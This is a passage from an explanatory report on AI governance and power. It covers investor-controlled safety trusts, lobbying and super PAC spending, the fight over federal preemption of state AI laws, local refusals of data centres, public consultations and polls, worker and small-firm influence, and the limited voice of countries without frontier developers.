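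Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of investors can abolish the trust. He thinks trustees who know this will push for safety without going too far. But a trust that backs down whenever investors object protects the public only when doing so costs investors little. The listing may also have changed who can abolish the trust. If abolishing it requires the same kind of vote as an ordinary resolution, the other shareholders have only 49.9 percent of the votes and can't do it without the founders.

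Three companies are too few to tell whether such guardians work, but their cases show that a board may be unable to use its legal powers when its staff can leave.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This gives directors more freedom, for example to refuse a high bid from a buyer they consider dangerous. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say it also leaves directors wide leeway to judge their own contribution to society. The public can't sue them for striking the wrong balance. Under Delaware law only shareholders can, and in a listed company those suing must together own about $2 million of shares, or roughly 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

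### Lobbying and election money

Companies can spend money to influence lawmakers. Meta reported about $26 million of federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Meta's total includes other subjects, such as privacy and children's safety, so it overstates the company's spending on AI policy.

Much more money has gone into elections, some of it through super PACs, which are American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who want light, uniform national rules for AI. Meta has committed about $65 million to its own groups, which focus on state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in February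 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. These figures predate the autumn campaign, so they understate what the two sides spent on the November 2026 elections.

The AI industry doesn't have a single position. Brockman and Anthropic were paying for opposing campaigns, although both signed the White House accord later that year.

The effect of the money is much harder to measure. Suppose a group backs 20 candidates, 17 of whom would have won anyway, and 18 win. The group can advertise a 90 percent success rate after changing one result. Donors also tend to choose politicians who already agree with them, so a friendly vote after a donation is weak evidence that the donation changed it. Election results can miss influence too, because a state legislator who fears a $10 million campaign may drop a bill without any money being spent. Better evidence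 would come from close races, or from politicians who changed their position after a group entered their race.

### Should federal law override state AI laws?

The dispute over state AI laws is a useful test of money's influence on policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Several of the largest technology companies and investors supported the measure, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December supporters tried again to pass a similar measure, this time through a defence bill, but failed.

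President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order gave the administration more ways to pressure states, but only Congress or a court can cancel a state law. The state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026 were still asking it not to override their laws.

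People who favour a single national law object to the cost of following 50 sets of rules and to the possibility that one large state can make policy for the whole country. Opponents reply that Congress has passed no general AI law to replace the state laws it would cancel. States have also acted when the federal government hasn't, as California did with SB 53 and its lawsuit against OpenAI.

The two sides are partly arguing about different proposals. A federal law that set strong safety duties and replaced weaker state ones would mainly move the power to decide from the states to the federal government. If a law instead cancelled state rules without replacing them, it would take that power from every state legislature and leave it with the developers. A compromise could set a national minimum and let states go further, but companies would still face rules that differ from state to state.

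### A data centre that a city refused

Residents come closest to real power over AI through local government, because companies need land, permits, water and electricity, and a city council can often refuse one of them.

In 2025 a developer asked the city of Chandler, Arizona, to rezone land for an AI data centre. Kyrsten Sinema, a former US senator who co-chairs an industry group, told local officials that the federal government would soon override cities on such decisions and that Chandler should set its own terms while it could. Residents sent in hundreds of objections, many about noise, water and electricity. On 11 December the council rejected the project 7–0.

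President Trump signed his order on state AI laws the same day. In it, he asked for a national law that would not override most state rules on data-centre infrastructure, so Sinema's warning was at best premature.

Chandler's residents got what they wanted, but a city council can decide only about land within its own limits. In August 2025 the council in nearby Tucson unanimously refused to annex the site of another large data centre, which would have needed city water. The refusal kept Tucson in control of its water but did not stop the project. The developer continued outside the city limits with an air-cooled design, and state regulators approved its electricity contract that December.

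If enough communities refuse data centres, they can still affect the whole industry. Rugaber and colleagues report that in September 2026 Trump said technology executives had agreed to win over communities by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs. He also suggested that continued opposition would force data centres overseas or to other locations. Companies rarely offer such concessions to people who can object to a project but can't block it. But a planning vote lets residents bargain only over a data centre's effects on their town, not over what the models inside it may do or who may use them.

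### Consultations, polls and public input

Public consultations cover more subjects but give people less power. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, it received more than 10,000 comments but did not have to follow any of them.

An American agency that makes an ordinary regulation must normally publish a draft and respond to significant objections, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency doesn't. Export controls, such as the November chip rule, are exempt from much of these requirements. Even where they apply, companies can pay lawyers and economists to write detailed objections, but a worried citizen usually can't.

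Opinion polls avoid that bias because the pollster chooses whom to ask. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of American adults were more worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent that it would go too far. This is good evidence of a general mood but much weaker evidence of support for any particular rule, since few respondents have a view on how many computing operations used in training should bring a model under a safety law. Polls also don't measure how much people care. A voter who wants stricter rules may still choose a candidate because of taxes or health care.

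Developers have tried asking the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. About half of the ideas participants supported matched Anthropic's existing rules. A small model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed similarly in language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting people with disabilities, to the rules for Claude 3.

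That effect is real, but Anthropic chose the question, the participants and which answer to use. More recently, Anthropic has invited the public to send in its hardest questions about AI and promised to show how it works to address them. People would have more power if a developer committed in advance either to adopt any principle that passed a fixed level of support or to explain publicly why it refused.

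### Workers and small firms

Employees of frontier developers have unusual influence because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision, and Anthropic's can vote on a director. Workers whose jobs AI may change lack this influence, and their best route to it is a contract with their employer. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from forcing them to use AI. They succeeded because they had a strong union and worked for a small group of studios that needed them. Freelancers, such as translators who lose customers to chatbots, have nobody to bargain with.

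Small firms have similar trouble being heard. Six of the largest companies signed the White House accord, but none of the businesses that build on their models did. Nearly 200 American start-ups wrote a joint letter to officials to defend their access to Chinese open-weight models. They still have that access, but the letter may have made little difference, because the administration had its own reasons to avoid friction with Beijing.

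### Countries without frontier developers

Most governments can regulate how companies use AI within their borders but have no say in how developers build it. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, customers worldwide lost access, but no other government had a say in the decision. Singapore and Brazil could not block the November rule that made chips harder for them to import.

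International forums have mostly given these countries only a chance to be heard, and sometimes not even that. In 2025 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. The UN has since tried to include them. In August 2025 its General Assembly created an annual dialogue on AI governance, open to every member state, and a scientific panel of 40 experts from around the world. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

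The panel can give small countries an independent source of advice, which matters when many of the experts work for developers. But it can't set rules, and neither the dialogue nor the international AI summits can bind anyone. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in a developing country. In September, the United States and China agreed between themselves to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

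A few countries without a leading developer can block supplies that AI developers need, such as the Netherlands, which licenses ASML's exports, and Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips. Others can gain some leverage by acting together. A country with 1 percent of a developer's customers can't credibly threaten to bar the developer from its market, but 20 such countries that set the same conditions for access would put a fifth of the developer's customers at risk. The European Union already works this way. Countries that want to copy it would first have to agree on the conditions, and each would have a reason to abandon the agreement if a developer offered it a data centre.
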